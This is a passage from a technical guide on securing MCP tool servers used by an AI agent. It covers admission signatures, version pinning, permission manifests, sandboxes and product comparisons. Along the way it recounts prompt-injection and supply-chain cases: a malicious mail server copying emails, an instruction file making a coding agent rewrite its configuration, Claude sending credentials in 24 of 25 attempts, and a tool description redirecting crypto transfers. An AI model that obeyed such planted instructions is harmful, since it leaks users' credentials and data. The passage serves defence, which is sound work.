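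A clean result is weaker evidence than a finding, because SandScope is designed to avoid tools that seem to write, delete or install things, and it cannot detect data that a server has encrypted or summarised. Postmark-mcp would also have been awkward to test, because the code that Snyk published shuts the server down at start-up unless it has a working Postmark login. A tester with dummy credentials would have seen only a failed start.

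With a real login, the hidden copy would have travelled inside the normal request to Postmark, without a connection to any new address. The tester could still have found it by sending one email and checking the Postmark account's log for extra recipients. Snyk and Koi also advised users to check their logs. For servers that act on outside systems, those systems' records are often better evidence than anything the server returns.

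### Deciding who may add servers

On a personal laptop, the user usually decides which servers to add. A company can give that decision to an administrator. Plugins are packages that can include connectors, and Anthropic's documentation describes controls over which ones an organisation's members may use. The shop could let its support worker request a server but leave the installation to whoever has checked it.

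The agent should not be able to add servers. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published in October 2026, describes how a planted instruction file could make a coding agent rewrite its own configuration. That configuration normally includes the host's list of servers, so an agent that can edit the list could add tools without the consent dialog. The shop should keep the list where neither the agent nor any server it calls can write to it, and let only a person change it.

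An organisation can also have its host check automatically that a server is approved. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) proposes that each server publish a short signed document at a standard web address. The document gives the server's identity, publisher, version and clearance, meaning the most sensitive class of data the server may handle. The organisation keeps a fixed list of the signing keys it trusts. Before the first tool call, the host makes the following checks and stops at the first failure.

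1. The document has the right format and describes an MCP server.
2. It includes a signature and identifies the key that produced it.
3. The key is on the organisation's list, has not expired, and has authority to approve the stated clearance.
4. The signature matches the document, so nobody has altered it since signing.
5. The clearance is high enough. Each level has a numerical rank, and a server with clearance s may do work that requires level r only if rank(s) ≥ rank(r).
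6. If the document lists particular web addresses, the server is at one of them.

In enforcing mode, the host refuses a server that fails its checks. In advisory mode, the host runs the same checks but only records a warning, and the application may continue. Advisory mode suits an organisation that wants to find out which of its servers would fail before it starts blocking them. It does not confine anything, because a person or program can ignore the warning. In both modes the host also keeps a list of permitted tools for each server, so approving a server does not approve every tool it might later offer.

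Metere works for Enclawed, the company whose software includes this system, and tested it himself. The host accepted two valid documents and rejected 12 invalid ones, each for the expected reason. A language model then generated 14,378 distinct forgeries, and the host rejected them all. The large number of forgeries adds little evidence, since the model had no trusted signing key and could have produced a valid signature only by extraordinary luck. The hand-written tests were more informative because they uncovered a flaw in an earlier version, which did not tie a document to the server's address.

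The scheme stops unknown servers and impostors if the organisation chooses its trusted signers well. It does not detect harmful changes to an approved server. The signed document contains no fingerprint of the server's code or tools, so an operator could rewrite the program and keep presenting the same document. Metere leaves misbehaviour within permitted tools to other controls, and lists quick revocation of a compromised key as future work.

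Public servers do not yet publish such documents either. To connect to Google's Gmail server, Enclawed relies on a manifest it signs itself and skips the check of the server's document. The signature then records that somebody approved the connection, and its value depends on how carefully that person reviewed it.

### Fixing the approved version

Once the shop has approved a local server, it should pin the version, which means specifying exactly which release to run. Many start commands fetch a named package and run it. If the command doesn't specify a version, it may fetch the newest release. A command the support worker approved months earlier would then run code that nobody at the shop has examined.

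A version number in the command prevents most such surprises. A cryptographic hash, a short value computed from a file's contents, is stricter. For practical purposes, any change to the file changes the hash, so the shop can detect altered code even if the version number stays the same. The shop also needs to pin the packages the server depends on, usually with a lock file that records their versions and hashes. Otherwise, a harmful update to one of them could reach the laptop without any change to the server's own version.

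The host should take the version from the package library or the hash and ignore the version the server reports. Version 1.0.18 of postmark-mcp, for instance, reported itself to hosts as 1.0.0.

A pinned server misses security fixes until somebody approves an update. One compromise is to wait a set time before adopting new releases. Koi's report appeared eight days after the malicious release of postmark-mcp, so an organization that took only releases at least two weeks old would have avoided it. The delay helps only if other people examine the release in the meantime, and the organization would need an exception for urgent fixes.

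### Reviewing every change

When a local server is updated, a reviewer can compare the old and new packages. In the postmark-mcp case, the comparison would have shown one added line containing an unfamiliar email address, which even a non-programmer might have questioned. Most updates change far more, and a developer can distribute code in a compressed form that people cannot easily read. A Chrome-style prompt for new permissions would not have exposed the postmark-mcp change, because a mail server already has permission to send mail.

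Tool definitions can change without a new version of the code, even on a local server, because the program can load its descriptions from the developer's website. Metere's examples are a read-only tool that later makes changes and a tool that gains a parameter for personal data. Because the model acts on descriptions, a new sentence in one can matter as much as new code.

A host can detect changes to a server's tool definitions by comparing hashes. When somebody approves the server, the host arranges each tool's name, description and argument schema in a fixed order and computes a hash for that tool. It does this again whenever it receives the list of tools. If a hash differs, the host can suspend that tool and show a reviewer the old and new text side by side. The fixed order prevents false alarms when a server sends the same items in a different sequence.

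The fingerprint should cover everything the server supplies for the model to read, including argument descriptions, tool annotations and general instructions. Because the tool list can vary with the login token, the host needs a separate record for each login. In the design Metere outlines, a monitor stores a record for each server and tool when the tool first appears after admission. The first inspection is therefore important, because a description that was harmful from the start would become the approved one.

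Version pins and fingerprints therefore detect different changes, and against postmark-mcp the result would also have depended on when the user installed it.

| Check | First installation after 17 September | Update from an earlier version |
|---|---|---|
| Look for the package in Postmark's documentation | Exposes the impostor | Exposes the impostor, if the user had not checked before |
| Read the start command | Shows an ordinary package name | Shows nothing new |
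| Pin the version | Keeps the malicious version in place | Keeps the clean version in place |
| Compare the code with an earlier release | Reveals the added line, if the reviewer can obtain that release | Reveals the added line |
| Compare fingerprints of tool definitions | Shows no change | Shows no change |
| Send a test email and read the account's log | Reveals the extra recipient | Reveals the extra recipient, if the user repeats the test |

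The shop can run fewer of these checks on its remote database server. It can record fingerprints of the tool definitions and repeat its tests, but it cannot pin the operator's code or compare one release with the next. If the operator, or an attacker who has taken over the operator's systems, changes the program but not the definitions, the shop may not detect the change. What the changed program can do with the shop's data then depends on the access the shop has given it.

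## Listing the permissions a server needs

Before the shop can limit that access, someone has to write down what each server needs. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) proposes AgentManifest, a permission manifest for MCP servers. It contains a short description for human reviewers and a list of permissions from a fixed vocabulary. A companion program, AgentBox, runs the server and blocks any access that isn't on the list.

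To build the vocabulary, Bühler and colleagues collected 16 uses of AI agents from 11 papers and matched the actions in each to Android permissions. They then compared the result with the permission system on Apple's desktop computers. They dropped permissions for phone hardware, merged near-duplicates such as precise and approximate location, and added some that desktop programs need. This left 18 permissions in five categories.

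| Category | Permissions |
|---|---|
| Files | Read; write or create; delete |
| System | Read environment variables; set them; run operating-system commands; list, stop or interact with other processes |
| Network | Make outgoing connections; accept incoming ones; use Bluetooth |
| Peripherals | Camera; microphone; speaker; screen capture |
| Others | Location; system notifications; read the clipboard; write to the clipboard |

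The manifest for the shop's file server would need to list only two permissions. It is modelled on one that Bühler and colleagues give for a general file server.

```json
{
  "description": "Reads price lists and fills in returns forms.",
  "capabilities": [
    "mcp.ac.filesystem.read",
    "mcp.ac.filesystem.write"
  ]
}
```

The support worker can check this list without reading any code. If it also included outgoing connections, she could ask the developer why a file server needs the network.

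### From a general permission to a folder or address

The manifest permits the file server to read and write files but doesn't specify which ones. The developer knows what the code does but not how the shop arranges its folders, so under AgentBound the developer declares general permissions in the manifest, and the user narrows them when the host first starts the server. The user approves a specific folder for each file permission, as read-only or read-write, and an exact address for each network permission.

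| Local server | Developer declares | Shop approves |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Read files; write files | Price-list folder, read-only; returns folder, read-write |
| Web and mail | Make outgoing connections; read environment variables | Addresses of the courier sites and the mail service; the one variable that holds the mail password |

The remote database server is not in the table because the shop cannot confine its process.

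A server gets access only if its manifest lists the permission and the user approves it. If someone at the shop tried to give the file server an environment variable, AgentBox would stop the launch because the manifest doesn't include that permission. The developer also cannot get access to a folder that the user has not approved.

Developers can also write fixed details into the manifest for the host to import, such as the address of the only service a server contacts. This saves the user some typing, but somebody should still read the address. Details that change from run to run need new consent each time.

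Even with a good manifest, a careless choice at the second stage can give a server too much access. Shen and colleagues give the example of a file tool that can access a user's entire home directory when it needs only one project folder. If the support worker made the same mistake with the manifest above, the file server could read her private login keys.

### What popular servers need

Bühler and colleagues produced manifests for 296 of the 300 most popular servers in PulseMCP, a public directory. Of these manifests, 83.1% listed outgoing network access, 79.6% reading environment variables, 74.1% reading files and 49.3% writing files. Few servers needed any other permission, such as running commands or using a camera.

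These figures imply that at least 57% of the servers need to both read files and contact the network, since the two percentages add up to 157. A server with both permissions can send out whatever it reads. So for most of these popular servers, the general list cannot prevent a leak, and protection depends on which folders and addresses the user approves.

Many servers need permission to read environment variables, partly because these often hold credentials. But the same environment may also contain keys for other programs. One developer who reviewed a manifest for Bühler and colleagues objected that the manifest should allow only the variables the server uses. AgentBound leaves that restriction to the second stage, when the user approves individual variables.

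Some servers already publish part of the necessary information. For example, an MCP Registry entry for a server that works with the Atlas database service names environment variables, describes their purpose and marks a login value as secret. A host could use such an entry to pass the server only those variables.

A server can still mishandle a credential it needs. *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analysed the code of 10,655 servers and found that 1,317 (12.4%) risked leaking sensitive data, for example by writing it to a log or including it in an error message that reaches the model. Credentials made up 56% of the sensitive items the paper identified in the servers' code. A manifest cannot prevent this kind of leak, but it can reduce the number of credentials exposed to it.

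The percentages for the 296 servers come from a language model that read each server's code, and they depend partly on the set of permissions the model was given. When Bühler and colleagues had the model use Android's permissions instead, the share of servers that needed to read files fell from 74.1% to 50.3%, and the share that needed the network rose to 90.5%. Android defines its storage permission differently, which may explain some of the fall.

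Bühler and colleagues conclude from this comparison that their vocabulary covers what real servers do. The Android version added a few permissions, such as reading text messages, but these belonged to servers that control a connected phone through typed commands, which AgentManifest already covers. However, the test was not demanding, because their software rejects any permission outside the chosen vocabulary. The model therefore could not have reported a need that neither vocabulary included.

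### Generating manifests automatically

Few developers are likely to write manifests for a system that hosts don't yet use, so Bühler and colleagues built a generator that drafts them.

1. A language model, GPT-5-mini, reads the server's code and documentation. It writes a description and lists the permissions the server needs, with a reason for each.
2. The generator repeats this step until it has five drafts, because the model's answers vary.
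3. A larger model, GPT-5, reads the drafts, checks them against the code and writes the final manifest.

Generating manifests for all 296 servers in both vocabularies cost $99.25, or about 17 cents per manifest. Two of the researchers also wrote manifests by hand, which took about 20 minutes per server.

Bühler and colleagues report that the generator is 80.9% accurate, based on developers' replies. They sent manifests to the developers of 96 servers and asked whether the permissions were correct and whether any were missing. About 71 did not reply, 17 accepted the manifest, 4 rejected it, and 4 were still discussing it when the researchers counted. The 80.9% appears to be the 17 acceptances divided by the 21 decisions.

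With so few answers, the true figure could be well above or below 80.9%, and developers who replied may differ from those who did not. Some acceptances were very brief, so it is hard to know how carefully those developers had checked. No developer reported a missing permission, but one pointed out that the server did not need permission to read local files because it worked only with online services.

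The researchers' own comparison was more thorough and showed a different pattern of errors. Two of them each wrote manifests for 24 servers, and they compared these 48 with the generated ones. They checked 17 permissions in each manifest, or 816 entries in total, and 787 matched, about 96.4% (the paper also gives 96.5%). In 23 of the 29 disagreements, the generator had omitted a permission, and in the other six it had added one.

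That percentage makes the generator look better than it is, because most of the 816 entries are permissions that a server doesn't need. If a typical server needs three or four of the 17, an empty manifest would agree with the human one on about four-fifths of the entries. By a stricter measure, 28 of the 48 manifests matched completely. Another 14 differed by one permission, and the worst differed by four.

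Bühler and colleagues also report that the generator found 96% of the permissions in the human lists. This does not fit the 23 omissions. If 23 were 4% of the permissions needed, the 48 servers would need about 575, or 12 each, but in the larger sample the four most common permissions together average fewer than three per server. If each server needed three or four, the generator would have missed about one in seven.

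Some omissions may occur because the generator skips the files of a server's dependencies to keep the amount of text manageable. A server may open files or contact the network through those packages. The generator also describes what the code does rather than what it should do, so its list for a malicious server could include the access the attack needs. The list is therefore a useful draft that a person still has to compare with the server's purpose.

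### Measurements of excess access

Several studies have examined how much access servers have in practice, but only some measure whether it exceeds what the servers need. The clearest evidence comes from *MAP* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2026), which examined 254 public database servers and compared the access requested in each server's setup instructions with the operations in its code. It sorted both into three levels: reading data, changing data and administering the database. For 207 servers (81.5%), the instructions requested a higher level than the code appeared to need.

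Forty-seven of the servers explicitly requested an administrator's account or all privileges, but the code of 31 of these only read and inserted rows. One server recommended an administrator's account to read three tables of metadata. Ma and colleagues also found usable database credentials written into the files of 46 servers, where limits on environment variables would not protect them.

The 81.5% figure may be too high for servers that accept any query the model writes, because those queries do not appear in the code. But the three levels miss some excess permissions. For example, a server that can read every table but needs only one counts as having the right level.

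Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, scanned the code of 2,562 servers for sensitive functions. They found network functions in 1,438 servers (56%), system functions such as starting other programs in 1,237 (48%) and file functions in 613 (24%). They conclude that servers frequently have excessive privileges, but their counts show only which functions servers use, and a server may need those functions, as a mail server needs the network.

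Li and colleagues also argue that less popular servers are riskier, but in their data popular servers seem to use sensitive functions more often. They base their argument on the 1,837 calls to sensitive functions that they attribute to servers with at most ten GitHub stars, far more than to any other group. However, the totals in their table add up to 2,562, the number of servers in the study, so the table seems to count servers instead of calls. The least popular group has the highest total because it contains the most servers. On this reading, system functions appear in 45% of the servers with at most ten stars and in 91% (43 of 47) of those with 1,001 to 10,000 stars.

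In *My Credentials, Please*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for access that does not match a server's stated purpose. A language model classified 4,806 servers and found signs of file access in 2,131 (44.3%), including 787 (16.4% of all servers) that it had not classed as file servers. They treat the mismatch as a coarse signal for further review, since a server that stores an agent's notes has a good reason to write files. They had no independent labels to measure the accuracy of this step.

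No comparable study exists of how honestly developers would fill in an MCP manifest, but research on agent skills offers a hint. A skill is a folder of instructions and scripts that an agent loads, and its author can list the tools it uses. The agent can then use those tools without a confirmation prompt, but unlisted tools aren't blocked. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,061 skills and found that only 770 declared anything. In 59% of those, the declaration left out something the skill's files could do.

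Earlier researchers found the opposite error on phones and in browsers, where developers requested more permissions than they needed. Pandey and colleagues attribute the difference to enforcement. An Android app doesn't work if its developer leaves out a permission it needs, while the author of a skill loses nothing by leaving out a tool. If hosts displayed MCP manifests without enforcing them, developers would have just as little reason to list everything, and users could see an incomplete list and feel safe with a server that can still reach everything.

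### Coarse and fine permissions

A reviewer can read a coarse list like AgentManifest's in under a minute, but each entry allows a lot. A fine-grained list, which names individual folders, addresses or database operations, limits the server more but takes longer to write and has to be updated more often.

A broad entry in a permission list can grant far more than a program needs. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) examines small programs that run on cloud providers' machines under lists of permitted operations. Some of these lists use wildcards, single entries that cover a whole group of operations. The study found that developers could remove 99.02% of the privileges in applications with wildcards.

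But a more detailed list takes more work to approve. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems for agents, ranging from fixed choices such as "always" or "never" to rules that users write as programs. They note that people overwhelmed by prompts often grant too many permissions. None of the 21 fully combined low user effort, formally defined rules and predictable enforcement.

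The vocabulary can also make fine distinctions but miss the ones that matter to users. AgentManifest separates reading the clipboard from writing to it, but it groups fetching a courier's page and emailing a customer together as outgoing connections. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tests rules about everyday consequences, such as spending, sending and deleting, with people who have no professional software background. Such rules are closer to what the support worker cares about, but an operating system can block a network address more easily than it can recognise that a message will spend money.

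A manifest can list permissions for the whole server or for each of its tools. The shop's file server might have one tool that reads price lists and another that fills in forms, but its manifest gives the whole program both permissions. Huang and colleagues suggest that servers declare a file scope for each tool, which a host could show to the user before approval and then enforce. Enforcing a scope for each tool would be harder than enforcing one for the whole server, because tools in the same process normally share its access.

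Even a fine-grained list of permissions cannot account for the task at hand. *SkillScope* (2026), a study of agent skills, points out that the same action can be legitimate for one task and excessive for another. The shop's agent needs to write to the returns folder when a customer returns an item, but not when a customer asks about a delivery. A fixed list has to grant write access during both tasks.

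How specific the shop's permissions should be depends on how often the details change. The file server's two folders rarely move, so naming them takes little work. Courier addresses change more often, and whoever maintains that list will be tempted to replace it with permission to contact any site.

### Signs of a wrong list

If a list is too narrow, the server may not start, or a tool may return an error when the shop moves its returns forms to a new folder. Most of the generator's mistakes were omissions, so they would tend to cause failures like these, but only once someone used the affected function. A feature that the shop needs once a year could fail months after everyone had accepted the list.

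A test before approval can find many such gaps. When Huang and colleagues drew up file limits for a tool, they ran an ordinary request under those limits and required it to succeed without a refusal. They caution that a successful request doesn't prove the limits are right, since limits that are far too loose would also pass.

A refusal can also mean the list is working. If the file server suddenly tries to open a folder of login keys, the shop should find out why before changing anything. Adding every refused item to the list will eventually give the server all the access it requests, including any that an attacker wants.

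A list that is too broad causes no errors, so people can overlook it indefinitely. Finding the permissions a server never uses requires a record of which files, addresses and variables it has used. Shen and colleagues describe how excess permissions build up as new features add them and nobody removes the old ones when a feature disappears. Whenever the shop reviews an update, it could compare the list with the record, remove what the server has not used, and repeat its tests. Before removing anything, it should check for rare needs, such as a folder that the server opens only for the annual stocktake.

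## Isolating a server that runs on the user's machine

A list of permissions protects the laptop only if something outside the server enforces it. MCP's security guide says only that hosts with one-click installation "should" run local servers in a sandbox. The official development kits don't provide a sandbox either and, according to Model Context Protocol, defend neither the client nor the local server it starts. The shop therefore has to add a sandbox itself or choose a host that has one, and then decide what the server may access.

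### Four kinds of boundary

A program opens files, makes connections and starts other programs by sending requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The usual ways to isolate a server differ mainly in what happens to these requests.

An operating-system sandbox runs the server on the user's own kernel, which blocks any request that breaks the rules for that process. A container also uses a shared kernel but gives the server its own file system, process list and network connection. A WebAssembly program runs inside another program, called a runtime, and can use only the functions that the runtime supplies. A virtual machine runs its own operating system, including a kernel, on simulated hardware.

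| Boundary | What separates the server from the laptop | Main costs | What stays shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox | Rules that the kernel applies to the process | Little delay, but some programs fail under the rules | The kernel and, often, most readable files |
| Container | A separate file system, process list and network | Building an image and starting the container | The kernel and any folders the user adds |
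| WebAssembly | A runtime with a short list of functions | Rebuilding the server in a compatible form | The runtime and whatever it passes through |
| Virtual machine | A separate kernel on simulated hardware | Memory, start-up time and another system to maintain | The software that runs the virtual machine, and any folders the user adds |

A flaw in a shared kernel can allow a program to escape a sandbox or container, which is why Anthropic describes a dedicated virtual machine as the strongest separation. On a Mac or Windows laptop, Docker Desktop, a widely used container program, runs its containers inside a Linux virtual machine, so they share that virtual machine's kernel rather than the laptop's.

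WebAssembly is attractive because, by default, a program can use only the files, environment variables and connections it has been granted. But most servers are ordinary programs that expect a full operating system, so SandScope, a testing program from Tan and colleagues, has to run them outside its WebAssembly environment.

A stronger boundary can also make a server harder to watch. Companies often install security software that monitors activity on each laptop, but it cannot monitor activity inside a virtual machine. *How we contain Claude across products* reports that corporate customers raised this problem with Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. Administrators can export event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is not live monitoring.

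The type of boundary may matter less than what it lets through. Anthropic reports that the established sandboxing software in its products held up, while flaws appeared in the parts it had written itself. A virtual machine with access to the support worker's whole home folder would protect her private keys less well than a simple sandbox that blocks access to them.

### Which folders the server can read and change

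A container or virtual machine starts without access to the user's files, and the user adds the folders they want to share. Operating-system sandboxes often allow access to much more from the start. The built-in sandbox in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets commands read almost the entire computer by default, including credential files. It limits writing to the working folder, a temporary folder and any others the user adds. Anthropic warns that the sandbox has no built-in list of credentials to block.

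Blocking the whole home folder and then reopening the few folders the server needs is safer than listing every sensitive folder, because the shop would probably miss some. Claude Code's settings allow this. For folders the server has to change, Cowork offers a mode that allows changes but not deletion, although a faulty server could still overwrite a form with nonsense.

Many file servers also check paths in their own code, but these checks are a poor substitute for a boundary, partly because they are hard to write correctly. Huang and colleagues used a language model to scan servers' code for path flaws. It flagged 10,304 possible flaws in 2,818 servers, of which 61.6% involved a weak or bypassable control and 36.4% a missing check. Most of the flagged flaws are unconfirmed, but the proportions suggest that adding a check often does not solve the problem.

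Symbolic links, which are small files that point to another location, are a common cause of such flaws. If a server approves the link's own path and then follows it, it can open a file outside the permitted folder. Anthropic advises developers to find out where a link leads before checking the path. In a container, a link to the support worker's key folder doesn't work unless somebody has added that folder to the container.

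Huang and colleagues tested whether an outside boundary could contain such flaws by planting a fake credential outside the folders each tool should need and running the server three times.

1. They sent a harmful request without a sandbox, and the server had to return the credential.
2. They sent a normal request with the sandbox on, and it had to succeed.
3. They repeated the harmful request with the sandbox on, and the credential had to stay out of the reply.

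Huang and colleagues confirmed 150 cases this way. The evidence was the exact text of the planted credential in 136 cases and something else, such as a file the server had written, in the other 14. The sandbox contained all 150, but this is not a success rate, because they counted a case only if it passed all three runs. The study does show that one set of limits can stop an attack without disrupting normal use or changing the faulty server.

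Write access is also risky because programs outside the boundary may later act on what the server wrote. A returns form could contain a macro that runs with the spreadsheet program's full rights when the support worker opens it. Coding tools are especially vulnerable because many load settings and commands from the project folder. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of attacks in which Claude Code acted on material from a project before the user had agreed to trust the project. Anthropic changed the program to wait for that agreement.

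Anthropic's sandbox-runtime, the open-source package behind Claude Code's sandbox, blocks writes to several such configuration files even inside a writable folder. On macOS it checks each write as it happens. On Linux it builds the list of blocked files only at launch, so it does not cover projects created later in the session. Anthropic therefore recommends reviewing writable folders after the agent has worked unattended.

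### Which environment variables the server receives

If the support worker's host has keys for three services in its environment variables, a server started normally inherits all three. A launcher can instead start the server with an almost empty environment and add only the variables on the server's list, such as the mail password.

The mail server still holds a real password, which it could copy to a log or send elsewhere. Claude Code can hide credentials from shell commands in its sandbox, but this feature does not cover MCP servers. A command receives a placeholder, and a proxy (a program that relays network traffic) outside the sandbox replaces the placeholder with the real credential in requests to permitted addresses. The proxy must decrypt the traffic to do this.

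Hiding the password would prevent a server from stealing it for later use, but a hostile mail server could still send unwanted mail while running. Addressing that requires limits in the mail account itself.

### Which programs the server can start

A server that runs a shell, a program that carries out typed commands, can do far more than the tools it lists would allow. In a container, the shop can remove the shell and any other unnecessary program from the image. Some servers need helper programs, and a sound boundary applies the same limits to them as to the server. Anthropic says that Claude Code's sandbox covers both a command and the processes it starts.

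A confined server can get around these limits by having a program outside the sandbox act for it. For example, programs can start and configure Docker containers through a control channel called a socket. A server with access to this socket could start a new container with the laptop's whole file system attached. Shen and colleagues advise never giving an MCP server's container access to the socket. For a similar reason, Claude Code's macOS sandbox blocks Apple Events, the messages that programs use to control one another.

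Shen and colleagues also recommend several layers of protection, including a read-only file system and a filter that limits which requests a container can make to the kernel. A limit on processor time and memory also prevents a faulty server from freezing the laptop, though it does not protect the shop's data.

### Which network addresses the server can reach

The file server needs no network access, so the shop can disconnect it from the network. The web and mail server needs an allow list, which a launcher can enforce in two ways.

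The launcher can look up the IP address of each permitted domain name and set a firewall to block all other addresses. This works for any kind of traffic, but a service's address may change while the tool server is running, and many websites can share one address, so permitting one site may permit others.

A proxy can check domain names instead of IP addresses. In Claude Code's sandbox on Linux, all of a command's network traffic has to go through a proxy outside the sandbox. The proxy still works when a site's IP address changes, but programs that ignore it, including most database drivers, cannot connect. By default, the proxy accepts the domain name the program gives without decrypting the traffic. Anthropic warns that a program might use this to reach a site that is not on the allowed list.

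The list should also cover the laptop's own services, because a database or debugging tool may accept connections from any program on the same machine without a password. In recent versions of Claude Code, the proxy refuses a permitted name that resolves only to a local address. Incoming connections need similar care because, according to the Model Context Protocol, an attacker may be able to reach an insecure server left listening on the machine. A server that uses only standard input and output does not need to listen for connections.

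File and network limits work best together. In a February 2026 exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt with instructions to read a file of cloud credentials and send them to an external address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Blocking access to the file or the address would have stopped the theft regardless of the model's behavior.

Data can still leak through a permitted address. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's service, so its allow list included that address. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could make Claude upload other files to the same service, using a key for the attacker's account. The proxy checked only the destination, so it let the files through. Anthropic changed the proxy to accept only requests that carry the session's login token, and now advises treating each permitted address as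 access to everything the service offers.

The malicious postmark-mcp package would have passed an address check for the same reason, since any working allow list would have had to permit Postmark.

### How AgentBox applies the limits

AgentBox, the companion program to AgentManifest, combines these controls in a Docker container. Bühler and colleagues designed it to run existing servers without changes.

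1. The user approves specific folders, variables and addresses within the limits of the server's manifest.
2. AgentBox creates a container with the approved folders, each read-only or read-write, and the approved environment variables.
3. A start-up program in the container downloads and installs the server's package while the network is still open.
4. The start-up program looks up the numerical address of each permitted site, adds these numbers to a firewall and blocks all other traffic.
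5. The server starts, and the host exchanges messages with it as usual.

The third step leaves a gap because packages can run their own code during installation, before the firewall is in place. A malicious package might be able to read an approved folder and send out the contents. The shop could avoid this by installing the server in an image beforehand, with no folders or passwords available.

AgentBox has detailed limits for files, variables and network addresses, but it can only allow or block access to cameras and microphones entirely. Bühler and colleagues say that finer control of devices, location, notifications and the clipboard would need a separate trusted program on the laptop.

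#### Security tests

Bühler and colleagues first wrote a malicious server that tried to steal a private login key, and ran it in three ways.

| Limits | Could it read the key? | Could it send the key out? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes |
| Network blocked | Yes | No |
| Files restricted as well | No | No |

Blocking a server's network connection doesn't fully protect the key. The server still sends its results to the model, and the model could pass the key to another server that has a connection. Limiting which files the server can read removes this danger, because the server never obtains the key.

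They then tested four servers from a public collection of attacks. Two of these, a maps server and a weather server, secretly replaced the address of the service they were supposed to contact. AgentBox blocked both because the new addresses were not on the list.

The container did not stop the other two attacks. In the first, the description of a server that tells the time contained instructions for the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers, which a different server would carry out. The transfer still went to a permitted service, with one parameter changed. In the second, a flaw in a server for the messaging service WeChat let a caller's input change the server's database queries. The container did not block these queries because the server was allowed to use the database.

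The third set contained ten deliberately vulnerable servers from a security-training project. Bühler and colleagues excluded one as too artificial because it returned access tokens in an error message. AgentBox could not stop two others, which injected instructions into the model without attacking the machine. It blocked attacks that tried to change files, run commands or contact unlisted sites.

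The researchers report that AgentBox blocked all nine attacks on the local environment across the public sets. These tests show that the container enforces a well-chosen list, but they give little evidence about whether ordinary users would choose one, because the researchers wrote many of the manifests by hand, checked the rest, and had one tester approve the permissions. The collection of attacks was also small. The server they excluded illustrates that even a perfect sandbox lets a server reveal credentials it legitimately holds.

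#### Speed tests

AgentBox makes servers slower to start. These are average startup times in milliseconds over five runs on a MacBook Pro and a Debian Linux virtual machine.

| Server | macOS, without AgentBox | macOS, with AgentBox | Debian, without AgentBox | Debian, with AgentBox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key theft demonstration | 157 | 359 | 176 | 608 |
| Maps | 79 | 237 | 76 | 395 |
| Weather | 554 | 643 | 620 | 857 |
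| Time | 342 | 502 | 495 | 676 |
| WeChat | 567 | 888 | 679 | 955 |

AgentBox added between 89 and 321 milliseconds to the startup times of the five servers on macOS, and between 181 and 433 milliseconds on Debian. The maps server took three times as long to start with AgentBox on macOS, but that added only 158 milliseconds. These figures leave out the time to download and install packages, so the first launch would take longer.

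AgentBox barely slowed a server once it was running. Bühler and colleagues repeated four common operations 1,000 times each: reading a variable, reading a file, writing a file and fetching text from a website. AgentBox added an average of 0.6 milliseconds per operation on macOS and 0.29 on Debian. A single reply from a language model takes far longer, so speed is a weak reason to leave a server unconfined. Setting up the limits and fixing what they break will probably be a bigger burden on the shop than the delay.

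### Isolation in current products

Several products now offer some of these controls, but a product with a sandbox does not necessarily put tool servers inside it.

| Product | Boundary around a local server | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's sandbox-runtime | Operating-system sandbox | The user has to start the server through it |
| Claude Code's built-in sandbox | None | Covers shell commands only |
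| Claude Cowork, local sessions | None | Servers run beside the virtual machine |
| Docker's MCP Gateway | Container | The server has to run through the gateway |
| VS Code | Operating-system sandbox | The user has to enable it for each server, on macOS or Linux |
| Microsoft's Wassette | WebAssembly | The developer has to build the tool for it |

#### Claude Code and sandbox-runtime

Claude Code's built-in sandbox is off by default, and turning it on does not confine local MCP servers, which keep the user's full access. To confine a server, the user can run it, or all of Claude Code, through sandbox-runtime. Anthropic still calls this package a beta research preview and says its settings may change. The package uses the sandboxing tools of macOS and Linux. Its Windows support is in alpha, an early test stage, according to Grida's *Sandbox Runtime (srt)*, a software developer's guide to the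 package.

By default, sandbox-runtime blocks the network and allows writing only to a few folders. If the default settings file does not exist, sandbox-runtime starts with these defaults without warning that the user's own rules are missing. If the file exists but is invalid, it does not start.

#### Claude Cowork

Cowork first ran the agent and its local servers inside a virtual machine. Anthropic later moved both out, though the code that Claude writes still runs inside. It moved the agent because the whole product became unusable when the virtual machine failed. The servers were also harder to audit inside it, updates to the virtual machine broke the software they depended on, and some servers needed to work with other programs on the laptop, such as a database.

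Anthropic now treats local servers in Cowork like any other software a user decides to install. This makes them more convenient and reliable, but the virtual machine no longer separates a malicious server from the user's files. Administrators can turn off local servers and desktop extensions on the devices they manage.

Cowork changed again in 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, sessions now run on Anthropic's servers by default, and local sessions remain for existing desktop installations. Local servers do not run in cloud sessions. But a cloud session can reach the user's device through the desktop app, so the administrator's restrictions on local servers still matter.

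#### Docker

Docker's *MCP Gateway* describes an open-source program that sits between hosts and servers. When an agent calls a tool, the gateway starts the tool's server in a container if it is not already running, gives the server its credentials and forwards the call. The gateway runs automatically in Docker Desktop if the user has enabled the MCP Toolkit feature.

According to its 2025 documentation, Docker gives each server one processor and two gigabytes of memory, with no access to files on the user's machine unless the user grants it. Docker also builds and signs the images in its catalogue. Optional settings check these signatures, log calls and block messages that appear to contain secrets.

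By default, a server may have broader network access than the shop wants. A log published by Collabnix, a community site about containers, shows the gateway starting a server on Docker's ordinary "bridge" network, which normally lets a container contact any outside address. The log covers one server under an earlier set-up, so the shop should test its own version. The command on the same page also gives the gateway access to Docker's control socket. The servers do not need that access, but the shop has to be able to trust the gateway with it.

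Docker Sandboxes separately isolates the agent in a small virtual machine and connects it to MCP servers through another gateway. According to Docker's *MCP gateway*, a program on the user's machine manages those servers and their credentials from outside the sandbox. Confining the agent this way therefore does not determine where each server runs.

#### VS Code and Wassette

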